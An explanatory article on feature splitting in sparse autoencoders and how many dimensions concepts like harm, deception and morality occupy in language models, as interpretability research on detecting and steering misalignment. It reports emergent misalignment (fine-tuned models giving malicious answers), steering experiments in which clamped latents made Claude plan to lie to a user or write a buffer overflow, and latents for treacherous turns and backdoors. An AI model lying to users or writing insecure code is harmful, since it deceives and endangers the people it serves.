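# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders and the dimensionality of value concepts in language models

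## What is being counted when a concept is called low-dimensional?

The dimensionality of a concept in a language model is the number of independent quantities needed to describe how the model represents that concept. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work internally, have tried to measure it for harm, deception, bias and morality, and their answers disagree. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) built a separate detector for each of 55 kinds of harmful content, from employment scams to weapons, and called the space that the detectors span "strikingly low-rank". Other researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into a catalogue of components. When they enlarge the catalogue, one broad component often splits into several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. The two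 findings can both be correct, because the first method counts the independent dimensions of the space that the detectors span, while the second counts components in a catalogue.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes it. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model still used in many experiments, the main activation at each layer has 768 numbers. Researchers treat it as a point in a space of 768 dimensions, or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

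Most work in this area starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, state as the view that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in activation space. On this view the activation for a French sentence about a dog contains an arrow for French and an arrow for dogs, each with a length that depends on how strongly the property is present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the idea as a sum:

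$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i\, w_i$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $f_i$ is the value of that feature on the current input. Most features have a value of zero on most inputs.

A space of $m$ dimensions can contain at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent a number of features $d$ greater than $m$ by using directions that are almost perpendicular. The features then interfere with each other, because a reading along one feature's direction also includes part of any overlapping feature that is present.

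Three features, A, B and C, can be represented in a plane by arrows of length 1, each at 120 degrees to the others. If only B is present, the reading along A's arrow is −0.5 instead of 0. A decoder that replaces negative readings with zero (an operation called ReLU) corrects this, so three features fit into two dimensions without error as long as they occur one at a time. If A and B occur together, the readings for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the decoder identifies the right two features but at half their strength.

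How many features a space can hold depends on how they are decoded. Shi and colleagues describe a case with two features in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions from a large stock, one can try to recover the stock from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a two-layer network that attempts this. Its first layer, the encoder, takes an activation $x$ and computes one number for each of its $F$ units, which researchers call latents:

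$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i} \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from those numbers:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i}$$

The vector $W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the arrow that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The terms written $b$ are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce a loss, which in the version that Templeton and colleagues used is

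$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i}\|_2 \right]$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, averaged over many activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the length of the vector that each active latent contributes, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy is traded for sparsity. The penalty includes the length of the decoder direction because training could otherwise make every $f_i$ tiny and every decoder direction long, which would bring the penalty close to zero without changing the reconstruction. Other designs penalise activity differently, and Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the second term simply as $\lambda$ times some function that grows as the code becomes less sparse.

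An SAE's dictionary size, $F$, is its number of latents, which the researcher fixes before training. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model of early 2024, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. All three averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token, and their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

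Over a sample of ten million tokens, roughly 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary never fired, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million "alive" latents, so the number of alive latents grew less than the dictionary sizes did. Leask and colleagues worked on GPT-2 Small with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, the largest having 128 latents for every dimension of the activation. They consider the choice of size subjective and advise researchers to try several.

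Many papers call latents "features", but the separate word "latent" is useful because it leaves open whether a given latent matches a property that the model represents as a unit.

### Probes and differences in means

An SAE needs no labels, but the two most common methods for finding the direction of a concept the researcher has already named, the difference in means and the linear probe, both start from labelled examples. Suppose a researcher collects two harmful and two harmless requests, and that each activation in the model has only two numbers, to keep the arithmetic simple.

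| Request | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| How do I make a bomb? | harmful | (1, 4) |
| How do I steal a password? | harmful | (1, 0) |
| How do I make soap? | harmless | (−1, 2) |
| How do I reset my password? | harmless | (−1, −2) |

The difference in means is the average harmful activation, (1, 2), minus the average harmless one, (−1, 0), which gives (2, 2). *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) computes its misalignment direction the same way, from a model's activations at one layer on its aligned and misaligned responses.

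A linear probe is a classifier that computes

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that the output serves as a probability that the request is harmful. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to fit the labels, and $w$ is then the concept direction. Shah and colleagues trained their 55 probes in this way, each on ten harmful prompts of one kind and ten ordinary ones.

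The two methods disagree on the four requests. The first number alone separates harmful from harmless, so a well-trained probe ends up pointing along (1, 0). The difference in means points along (2, 2), 45 degrees away, because the second number, which mostly tracks whether the topic is chemistry or computing, is also higher on average for the harmful pair. Along that direction, stealing a password and making soap get the same score.

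Each method also returns exactly one vector for each label, regardless of the concept. A successful probe shows that one direction is enough to read the label from the examples used, but other directions may carry the same information. Shi and colleagues grade evidence about features on a six-level scale and place a successful probe near the bottom. Claims near the top require a researcher to intervene on the feature and measure the change in behaviour.

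### Four counts

The simplest count for an SAE is the number of latents that respond to a concept. For deception, for example, a researcher reads the texts on which latents fire, decides which latents concern deception, and counts them.

Principal components are perpendicular axes, ranked by how much of the variance in a set of vectors each captures. The vectors may be activations or concept directions such as the 55 harm probes. The effective rank is the number of components needed to reach a chosen share of the variance, for instance 95%.

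Erasure rank is the number of directions a researcher must remove from the activations so that a given class of classifier can no longer detect the concept. For linear classifiers, removal is complete when none can predict the concept's label better than a constant guess, a condition called linear guardedness.

The last count is the number of directions needed to control what a model does. Researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations as it runs, or ablate the direction by projecting it out. In emergent misalignment, for example, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or poor medical advice, makes it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, ablating a single direction cut the rate of misaligned answers from 11.25% to 1%. Ablating a direction taken from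 a model trained on bad medical advice also cut the rate in a model trained on extreme-sports data, from 20.2% to 4.5%. This transfer is good evidence that the two models share something, though further directions may account for the remaining 4.5%.

These counts can differ even within a single study. Shah and colleagues found that one component accounted for most of the variation among their probes. Yet when they removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probes were also highly accurate, so removing one direction did not erase the concept. OpenAI used an SAE on GPT-4o and found a set of "misaligned persona" latents that were more active in emergently misaligned models. Misalignment was most sensitive to steering with one of them, so the count is one if it includes only the best steering direction and several if it includes every latent in the set.

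Such disagreements need not involve any mistake. Suppose a model represents the time as the position of the tip of a clock's minute hand, in a plane within its activation space. Over an hour the tip traces a circle, and the horizontal and vertical axes each carry half of the variance. Any variance threshold above 50% therefore gives two principal components.

An SAE can cover the same circle with any number of latents. Suppose that exactly one latent fires at each position, at the strength that minimizes the error, and that the decoder directions are equally spaced. The average squared error is about 18% of the hand's squared length with four latents, 5% with eight, and 1.3% with sixteen. Each increase improves the reconstruction while L0 stays at 1, and nothing about the circle determines where to stop. If two latents may fire together, four of them (pointing up, down, left and right) can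 reconstruct every position exactly. Researchers call the covering of a continuous shape by many latents manifold tiling. Circular arrangements also occur in practice. Leask and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues in which a cluster of GPT-2 latents forms a cycle for weekday names.

On the clock, the erasure rank depends on which label is being hidden. Hiding whether the hand is in the first or second half of the hour requires removing only the horizontal axis, because the height of the tip runs through the same values in both halves. Hiding which quarter of the hour it is requires removing the vertical axis too, because height still separates the two quarters at the top of the dial from the two at the bottom. If the later layers of the model respond only to the horizontal position, steering along that single direction controls behaviour, even though the time occupies two dimensions.

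### Compact values and the argument about learning them

The number matters partly because it affects how developers can intervene on misalignment. According to *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, if a model has one shared representation of misalignment in a simple form, such as a direction, developers can intervene on it without worrying about kinds of bad behaviour they have missed. But if insecure code, hostility to humans and power-seeking each have separate representations, developers must suppress them one by one and can never be sure that the list is complete.

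Compact representations are also used to argue that human values are easy for a model to learn. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Beren Millidge (2024) calls values "relatively computationally simple". He cites reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training according to human preferences. A reward model is often a small network, or even one linear layer, on top of the internal states of a much larger model. A linear layer that outputs a single score is mathematically a direction, like a probe's $w$, so its success would mean that much of what people prefer can be read along that direction. Millidge adds that models have ample data on values because people write about them constantly, and that judging a situation is generally easier than bringing it about.

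Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a similar argument in their essay *AI Is Easy to Control*. Pope restated it in a comment on Nate Soares's *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), saying that human values are easy to learn and easy to connect to decision-making, so an AI growing more capable would become aligned before it could destroy civilisation. Soares had objected that the essay conflated two claims, as he had never doubted that an AI could work out what humans want but did not expect it to care by default. Pope replied that Soares had misread the argument, which concerned the order in which a model learns concepts and how readily it comes to act on them.

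Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about advanced AI, gave the geometric evidence some weight. In a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025), he called the discovery of emergent misalignment possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that good things were becoming tangled together in a "central preference vector". He added that this did not change the outcome he expected. He and Soares explain why in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that a "goodness" direction inside a model is "the real deal", since many things correlate with goodness but diverge from it in important cases. The vector might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus. They also think a model can have a concept of goodness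 without that concept driving what it does.

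## What happens to a feature when the dictionary grows?

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) first described and named feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They used a one-layer language model, which was small enough for them to train and compare many dictionaries. Their SAEs reconstructed the output of the layer's 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

### Base64 and the word "the"

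One example is base64, a way of writing files as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. In the dictionary of 512 latents, one latent fired on every token in these strings. The dictionary of 4,096 had three base64 latents, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

Of the three latents, one fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third had no obvious rule until Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. It fired on base64 strings that encode plain text. The letter and digit latents make the model predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives much less weight to further digits. This is probably because the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, merges two neighbouring digits into one token, so a second digit cannot follow a token that holds only one.

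Latents for common words split too. The smallest dictionary has a latent for "the" in mathematical writing, which raises the probability of general terms such as "denominator" and "theorem". The dictionary of 16,384 latents has one for "the" in machine learning writing, which raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". One of the larger dictionaries contains over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts.

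When the dictionary grows, several narrower latents may replace a broad one. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into separate latents for question marks, full stops and commas. The larger dictionary then has no latent for punctuation in general, even if the model uses that category.

Bricken and colleagues found that latents from a small dictionary sometimes merge as well as split on the way to a larger one, so they do not form a family tree in which each broad latent has its own descendants. They linked latents from different dictionaries when their firing patterns had a cosine similarity above about 0.4. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular.) Because latents can merge, a count of one latent's "descendants" depends partly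 on how the researcher draws the links.

### Eleven latents for San Francisco

Templeton and colleagues found the same effect in Claude 3 Sonnet. A latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary became two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The finer latents pointed in similar directions to the original and had related but narrower meanings. Latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, for instance, lay near the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge.

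The dictionary grew 32-fold over this range, but many of the added latents were dead (they never fired), so it makes more sense to compare the split with the number of alive latents:

| Dictionary size | Dead | Alive latents | San Francisco latents | San Francisco latents per million alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million | 1 | 0.97 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.73 million | 2 | 0.73 |
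| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.74 million | 11 | 0.94 |

From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the number of alive latents grew by a factor of 11.4 and the number of San Francisco latents by a factor of 11. San Francisco latents therefore made up a nearly constant share of the alive latents, about one in a million. If that held for all concepts, we could learn little about a concept from its number of latents alone, since doubling the number of alive latents would double it.

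One case is not enough to establish this. Templeton and colleagues chose San Francisco to illustrate splitting, so it probably splits more than a typical feature. The counts are also very small. If the smallest dictionary had contained two San Francisco latents, their growth would have been 5.5-fold, about half the growth in the number of alive latents.

The alive counts are also uncertain. A latent that fires on average once in ten million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of ten million, so some of the "dead" latents in the largest dictionary may only fire rarely. A latent can also be alive without representing anything. Bricken and colleagues found that many of their dictionaries contained a cluster of latents that fired on roughly one token in ten million. They could interpret almost none of these and concluded that the cluster was probably an artefact of training. Neel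 Nanda, an outside researcher, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and found no dead latents, but more than half of his latents belonged to a rarely active cluster. Nearly all the latents in that cluster shared the same encoder direction, which he could not interpret.

Growth can also be much slower than in the San Francisco case. *ELROND* (2026) studied a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and trained SAEs on gradients for a single concept, "monster". These gradients measure how small changes inside the model affect its output. The number of latents used by at least one of 50,000 inputs rose from 1,497 in a dictionary of 2,048 to 9,228 in a dictionary of 65,536. The dictionary grew 32-fold while the number of latents in use grew sixfold, and *ELROND* concludes that most of the added capacity goes unused. Even so, the count shows no sign of levelling off. Each doubling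 of the dictionary raised it by 41% to 49%, and the last doubling raised it by 41%.

### How common a concept must be to get its own latent

Templeton and colleagues also tested which concepts have a latent. They took four families of concepts (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) with 100 to 200 members each, and favoured single-word names with few other meanings. For each concept, they gave Claude a short prompt that named it and recorded the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude then explained what each latent responds to, and a human judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept.

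The result depended closely on how often the name occurs in text. Elements that writers mention often almost always had a latent, while elements that they rarely mention did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of its own latent was close to one over the number of alive latents:

$$f_{1/2} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}$$

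By this rule, a concept must occur about once in a million tokens to have an even chance of being represented in the smallest dictionary, and about once in twelve million for the largest. The measured thresholds were slightly lower. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries almost coincided. They infer that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive latents.

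A concept without its own latent may still be present in the model. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary. An SAE can also represent a concept by combining latents. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together pick out New York City.

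The frequency rule offers one explanation of why San Francisco latents might multiply in step with the dictionary. Suppose that the narrower topics within San Francisco follow Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the $n$th most frequent item has a frequency proportional to $1/n$. If that frequency is $c/n$, a topic gets its own latent when

$$\frac{c}{n} \geq \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad n \leq c\,N_{\text{alive}}$$

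The number of latents is then $c\,N_{\text{alive}}$, proportional to the size of the alive dictionary. If the frequencies fall faster, as $1/n^2$, the number grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size, or by a factor of 1.41 for each doubling. That is close to the rate for "monster", though the match may be a coincidence. If this explanation is right, the count of eleven depends on the size of the dictionary and how often people write about different parts of the city, so a different sample of text could produce a different count from the same model.

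Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's latent depends on its frequency in Claude's training data or in the SAE's, because the two mixtures of text were very similar. The evidence for the rule also comes from things with distinctive names. Researchers could not count occurrences of deception or fairness in the same way, because neither has a single word that identifies it.

### Separating finer latents from new ones

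Some of the latents in a larger dictionary capture new material rather than splitting an existing latent. Near the Golden Gate Bridge latent, the two larger Claude dictionaries contained a group of latents for earthquakes, while the smallest had nothing similar. Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to find out how much of a dictionary's growth is splitting and how much is new material. They applied it to their eight GPT-2 dictionaries and to two dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

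Stitching builds a hybrid from two SAEs trained on the same activations. The researcher chooses a set $A$ of latents from the smaller SAE and a set $B$ from the larger one, and adds up their contributions:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i \in A} f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i + \sum_{j \in B} f_j(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_j$$

The offset $b$ is an average of the two SAEs' offsets, weighted by the number of latents from each. The two offsets were almost identical, so this choice made little difference.

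The basic test is to add one latent from the larger SAE to the complete smaller SAE and see whether the reconstruction improves. Let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of an activation that the smaller SAE fails to rebuild. If the added latent has strength $f$ and a decoder direction $w$ of length 1, the squared error changes by

$$\|r - f w\|^2 - \|r\|^2 = f^2 - 2f\,(w \cdot r)$$

If the smaller SAE missed the property entirely, $w \cdot r$ is about $f$, and the error falls by $f^2$. If it had already reconstructed the property, $w \cdot r$ is about zero, and the error rises by $f^2$ because the hybrid now includes the property twice.

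Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues used a shortcut. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the decoder direction in the smaller one with the highest cosine similarity. They called the latent "novel" if that similarity was below a threshold and a "reconstruction latent" if it was above. They set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 because adding latents below that value tended to reduce the error, while adding latents above it tended to increase the error. For Gemma, the change came at about 0.4.

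A simple case shows why the boundary might lie near 0.7. Suppose an activation consists only of the larger SAE's latent, $x = f w$, and the smaller SAE rebuilds it as well as it can with one latent whose direction has cosine similarity $c$ with $w$. The smaller SAE then recovers a share $c^2$ of the component along $w$, so $w \cdot r = f(1 - c^2)$. Adding the larger SAE's latent changes the error by

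$$f^2 - 2f^2(1 - c^2) = f^2\,(2c^2 - 1)$$

This is negative when $c$ is below $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. If several latents in the smaller SAE jointly cover the direction, the added latent can be redundant even when its best single match is weaker. That may help explain the lower threshold for Gemma.

One novel latent in the GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest matches in the dictionary of 768 have a cosine similarity of about 0.3. When this latent is active, the average squared error of the smaller SAE rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while that of the larger SAE rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. The larger dictionary has 657 latents that fell below the threshold, and adding them to the smaller one cut its error by almost 10%.

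Reconstruction latents need different treatment because adding them duplicates what the smaller SAE already does. Leask and colleagues linked a latent in one dictionary to a latent in the other whenever their similarity exceeded the threshold. They grouped linked latents into families and swapped one whole family at a time, removing the smaller SAE's members and inserting the larger SAE's. In a simple split, one latent in the smaller dictionary is linked to two or more narrower latents in the larger one. Some latents in the larger dictionary, however, were linked to several in the smaller one, as in the merging that Bricken and colleagues had seen.

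The researchers converted one SAE into the next size up by adding the novel latents and then swapping the families, and repeated this from 768 latents to 12,288. Adding novel latents raised L0, the number of latents active at a time, while swapping families lowered it on average. The swapped-in latents therefore mostly cover information the smaller SAE already captured, using fewer active latents. The same procedure worked for the two Gemma dictionaries.

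### How much of the growth is splitting?

When the GPT-2 dictionary first doubles, from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 latents (43%) in the larger dictionary are novel and the other 879 are reconstruction latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* puts the typical novel share on doubling lower, at one-third. Some mismatch would occur even without a change of size, since 6% of latents had no match above the threshold when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size.

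These shares imply a modest average rate of splitting. If a dictionary grows from $N$ to $2N$ latents and one-third of the new dictionary is novel, the other $\tfrac{4}{3}N$ latents represent what the original $N$ did. An average latent therefore becomes 1.33 latents with each doubling. The largest Claude dictionary is five doublings larger than the smallest, so an average latent would become about four over that range, while the San Francisco feature became eleven. The comparison is rough because the models and the methods of matching latents differ, but it suggests that San Francisco split more than average.

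The estimate may be too low, however, because the threshold can put the products of a split in the novel group. If a broad latent's direction is the average of $k$ perpendicular narrower directions, its cosine similarity with each is $1/\sqrt{k}$. With two narrower latents this is 0.71, just enough for them to count as reconstruction latents at the GPT-2 threshold of 0.7. With three it is 0.58, and all three count as novel, even though together they replaced the broad one. They do reduce the error, since the smaller SAE could not tell the three cases apart. A "novel" latent therefore adds information, but the smaller dictionary may already have had a latent for the same subject. In practice the products of a split often point in similar directions, which makes such mislabelling less common. If each pair had a cosine similarity of 0.5, their similarity to the broad latent would stay above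 0.7 however many there were.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a similar mixture in embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to represent whole texts. It matched each latent in a larger SAE to its nearest neighbour in a smaller one. Some latents recurred across sizes, while some of the novel ones shared little meaning with their nearest neighbour and rarely fired on the same texts as it did.

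### Does the count ever level off?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features" that an SAE would find if its dictionary were large enough. Each latent in a small dictionary would then stand for a cluster of similar true features, and the number of latents for any concept would eventually stop rising as the dictionary grew. They also said that some features might be continuous shapes. In that case there may be no correct number of latents, and splitting could go on indefinitely, as with the latents that cover the path of a clock hand.

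The average squared error of the GPT-2 dictionaries fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, and it was still falling at the largest size. The reduction per doubling shrank from 18% for the first to 6% for the last. L0 stayed between 42 and 44 over the four largest dictionaries, so the later improvements did not come from using more latents at once. This pattern is consistent with both a finite set of features, many of them rare, and a continuous shape that larger dictionaries cover more finely.

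In a toy task, the researcher knows roughly how many features there should be. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained small networks on three tasks, each of which was to judge whether a four-bit string contains an odd or even number of ones. The networks had 64 hidden neurons, and the SAEs had between 32 and 1,024 latents. The measured number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew when the sparsity penalty was at least 0.1, but kept rising at every size tested when the penalty was 0.01. The paper attributes this rise to the SAE breaking single features into spurious pieces. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

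The plateau shows that the feature count need not grow without limit. But the penalties that produced it are specific to that task, and nobody knows the right number of features in a large language model in advance, so a researcher cannot use the plateau to decide which setting is correct. The paper recommends keeping the SAE's configuration the same when comparing models, because the absolute counts depend on it.

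## Do features for danger, deception, bias and ethics split as well?

Base64 and San Francisco are easy to recognise in text, so researchers can follow their latents from one dictionary to the next. Deception and bias are harder to identify. There is direct evidence that large dictionaries contain many narrow latents for such concepts, but the evidence that these replaced a broader latent as the dictionary grew is mostly indirect.

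### The safety latents of Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues searched their Claude dictionaries for latents connected with ways in which a model could cause harm. Leaving aside latents for how Claude represents itself, the main text of their paper identifies sixteen by number. Six come from the smallest dictionary (1M) and ten from the largest (34M). These are some of them:

| Latent | Dictionary | An example of what it fires on |
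|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 1M | a "black ops" mission |
| Unsafe code | 1M | security vulnerabilities |
| Sycophantic praise | 1M | extravagant flattery of an emperor |
| Internal conflict | 1M | a man in a terrible quandary |
| Influence and manipulation | 34M | advice on winning over a boss |
| Treacherous turns | 34M | a company that adds advertising once it dominates a market |
| Biding time | 34M | a character who waits years for revenge |
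| Gender-bias awareness | 34M | the ratio of female to male nurses |
| Backdoors | 34M | hidden ways into a computer system |
| Biological weapons | 34M | the use of diseases as weapons |

Some latents are less specific to AI than their names suggest. In AI safety, a "treacherous turn" is when an AI that has behaved well turns on people because it has become strong enough to succeed. The latent with that name also fires on text about businesses and prosecutors that break their word once they have the advantage. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of such latents, since a model that can represent lying does not necessarily lie.

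They also tested whether the latents affect what Claude writes by "clamping" one at a time, which means holding it at a fixed value while the model runs. With the secrecy latent at five times its highest observed value, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. With the unsafe code latent at the same multiple, it wrote a C program that copied text into a space one byte too small. Clamping the gender-bias latent made Claude complete a sentence about a nurse with female pronouns, though it had used both "he" and "she" before.

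These experiments usually required setting a latent to a value beyond any it had reached on the SAE's training text. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because several related latents normally fire together, so changing only one has a weak effect. If so, each of these latents carries only part of what the model represents about its subject.

### Did any of them come from a split?

The paper's main text traces only one feature, San Francisco, as it splits across the three dictionaries. It does not trace any of the sixteen safety latents this way.

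The names suggest splitting. Secrecy, in the smallest dictionary, is a broad idea, while biding time and treacherous turns, in the largest, are narrower forms of concealment. But a latent in the largest dictionary may instead represent something the smaller dictionaries missed altogether, as the earthquake latents did. Biological weapons may come up too rarely in text to have a latent in a dictionary of 1 million. The smallest dictionary may also contain a manipulation latent that the researchers did not present.

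A researcher could trace a split by searching the two larger dictionaries for decoder directions similar to that of the secrecy latent. If it had split, each matching latent would fire on part of the text that activates the secrecy latent, and together they would cover most of that text. Stitching would provide a further check, because replacing the broad latent with the narrower ones should not worsen the reconstruction.

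The paper's closest example is a map of the latents around "internal conflict", drawn from all three dictionaries and arranged by the similarity of their decoder directions. A region for balancing trade-offs lies next to one for opposing principles and legal conflict, while emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt lie further away. These regions blend into one another, whereas a similar map around an immunology latent shows distinct clusters, such as one for specific diseases and another for vaccines and other techniques.

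The map shows that Claude's dictionaries distinguish several kinds of conflict, but not that the internal conflict latent split into them, because latents can be close together on the map without one having split from the other. A latent for legal conflict, for example, could have existed in the smallest dictionary alongside the one for internal conflict.

Even a latent that looks broad may cover only part of its subject. In the smallest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found a latent that fires on division by zero, invalid inputs, and misspelt variable names in Python, C and Scheme, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. They call it a code error latent but suspect that many other latents represent different kinds of error.

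It would still be surprising if safety concepts did not split. The earlier estimate from GPT-2 implies that an average latent splits into about four over this range of sizes, and nothing about secrecy or internal conflict suggests that these concepts should be exempt. Templeton and colleagues list "messy feature splitting" among the ways their safety results could mislead. They write that some results might change if an SAE grouped the fine-grained concepts about AIs or dishonesty differently, though they had seen no evidence of this.

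### Ten latents for each moral foundation

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies ethics more systematically. It starts from Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concern into Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity. A rival theory in psychology holds that all moral judgement comes down to perceived harm. If models represented morality this way, the five foundations should lie along a single direction.

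The researchers collected just over 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation, most of them written by a language model and reviewed by people. A typical Care scenario describes a girl smirking at a stranger who drops a phone. They also collected a similar number of scenarios about breaches of social convention. For each foundation and each layer, they computed the difference in means between the moral scenarios and the convention ones. This gave five concept directions per layer in each of 14 models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters.

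Yu and colleagues then looked for SAE latents similar to these directions in the four models for which they had suitable SAEs. Three of the SAE sets had about 131,000 latents at each layer and the fourth had 32,768. At every fourth layer, they ranked all the latents by the cosine similarity between their decoder directions and the foundation's direction, and kept the top ten. The researchers chose the number ten, so it does not measure how many latents represent a foundation. They used only one dictionary size for each model, so the study cannot show whether a moral latent splits as the dictionary grows.

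To find out what the chosen latents represent, the researchers ran 50,000 web documents through the models and collected the passages on which each latent fired most strongly. GPT-5.1 described the pattern in each latent's passages, and assigned the latent a moral foundation only if the evidence was strong. Three psychology experts and two computer science students checked the assignments and corrected about 8% of them.

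Some latents within the broad moral concept of Care are narrow and clearly moral. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, one Care latent responds to graphic descriptions of extreme suffering, and another to efforts to detect and prevent harmful misconduct. In Qwen2.5-7B, separate Care latents respond to bullying and to empathy.

Other assignments are doubtful. A latent for the word "assistant" in job titles, such as "assistant professor", counts as Authority, and one for the strength of evidence in medical studies counts as Fairness. The paper's text describes latent 90260 at layer 19 as a Care latent that tracks emotional distress, but its table lists the same latent under Authority and describes it as concerning organisational management. Latents like these may share vocabulary or tone with the scenarios without representing the moral concern.

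Loyalty shows how much the number of latents found for a foundation depends on the method. Yu and colleagues selected ten Loyalty latents per layer by cosine similarity, as they did for the other foundations, but GPT-5.1 assigned no latent to Loyalty with high confidence. They attribute the lack of high-confidence assignments to the limited sample of documents rather than to the absence of Loyalty from the models.

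Counting latents across layers may also count the same property more than once. In the Llama model, a latent at layer 7 and another at layer 15 both carry the label "Descriptions of large-scale suffering and atrocities". They belong to different SAEs but may represent the same property at two stages of processing. Selecting ten latents for each of five foundations at each of seven layers gives 350 selections, but this total is not an estimate of how many parts morality has.

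The number of foundations is uncertain. Yu and colleagues present their results as support for the view that morality has several irreducible dimensions, but in their pairwise comparisons, Loyalty and Authority were hardly separable in any of the 14 models. For each pair, they measured the gap between two sets of Reddit posts along the direction that contrasts the two foundations, in units of the typical spread within each set. In the instruction-tuned Llama 8B model, this gap was 0.07 for Loyalty and Authority, compared with 0.82 for Sanctity and Authority. Across most models, Care and Sanctity were distinct while the other three foundations formed a group, which is more than one dimension but fewer than five well-separated ones.

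The directions used to choose the latents are also imprecise, and their errors affect which latents are listed as nearest. Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the untuned model with the clearest separation, a post about a given foundation scored higher than a baseline post in about 66% of comparisons on average, while chance would give 50%.

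### What steering the moral latents did

Yu and colleagues next asked whether the selected latents influence moral answers. For each foundation they scaled the ten decoder directions $d_i$ to length 1, added them together and scaled the sum to length 1:

$$v_{\text{steer}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10} d_i}{\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{10} d_i\right\|}$$

They added multiples of this vector to the activations, up to 20% of the average activation's length, while the model answered a standard questionnaire about moral values. In 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation, the vector built from latents changed the answers more per unit of steering than the original foundation direction did.

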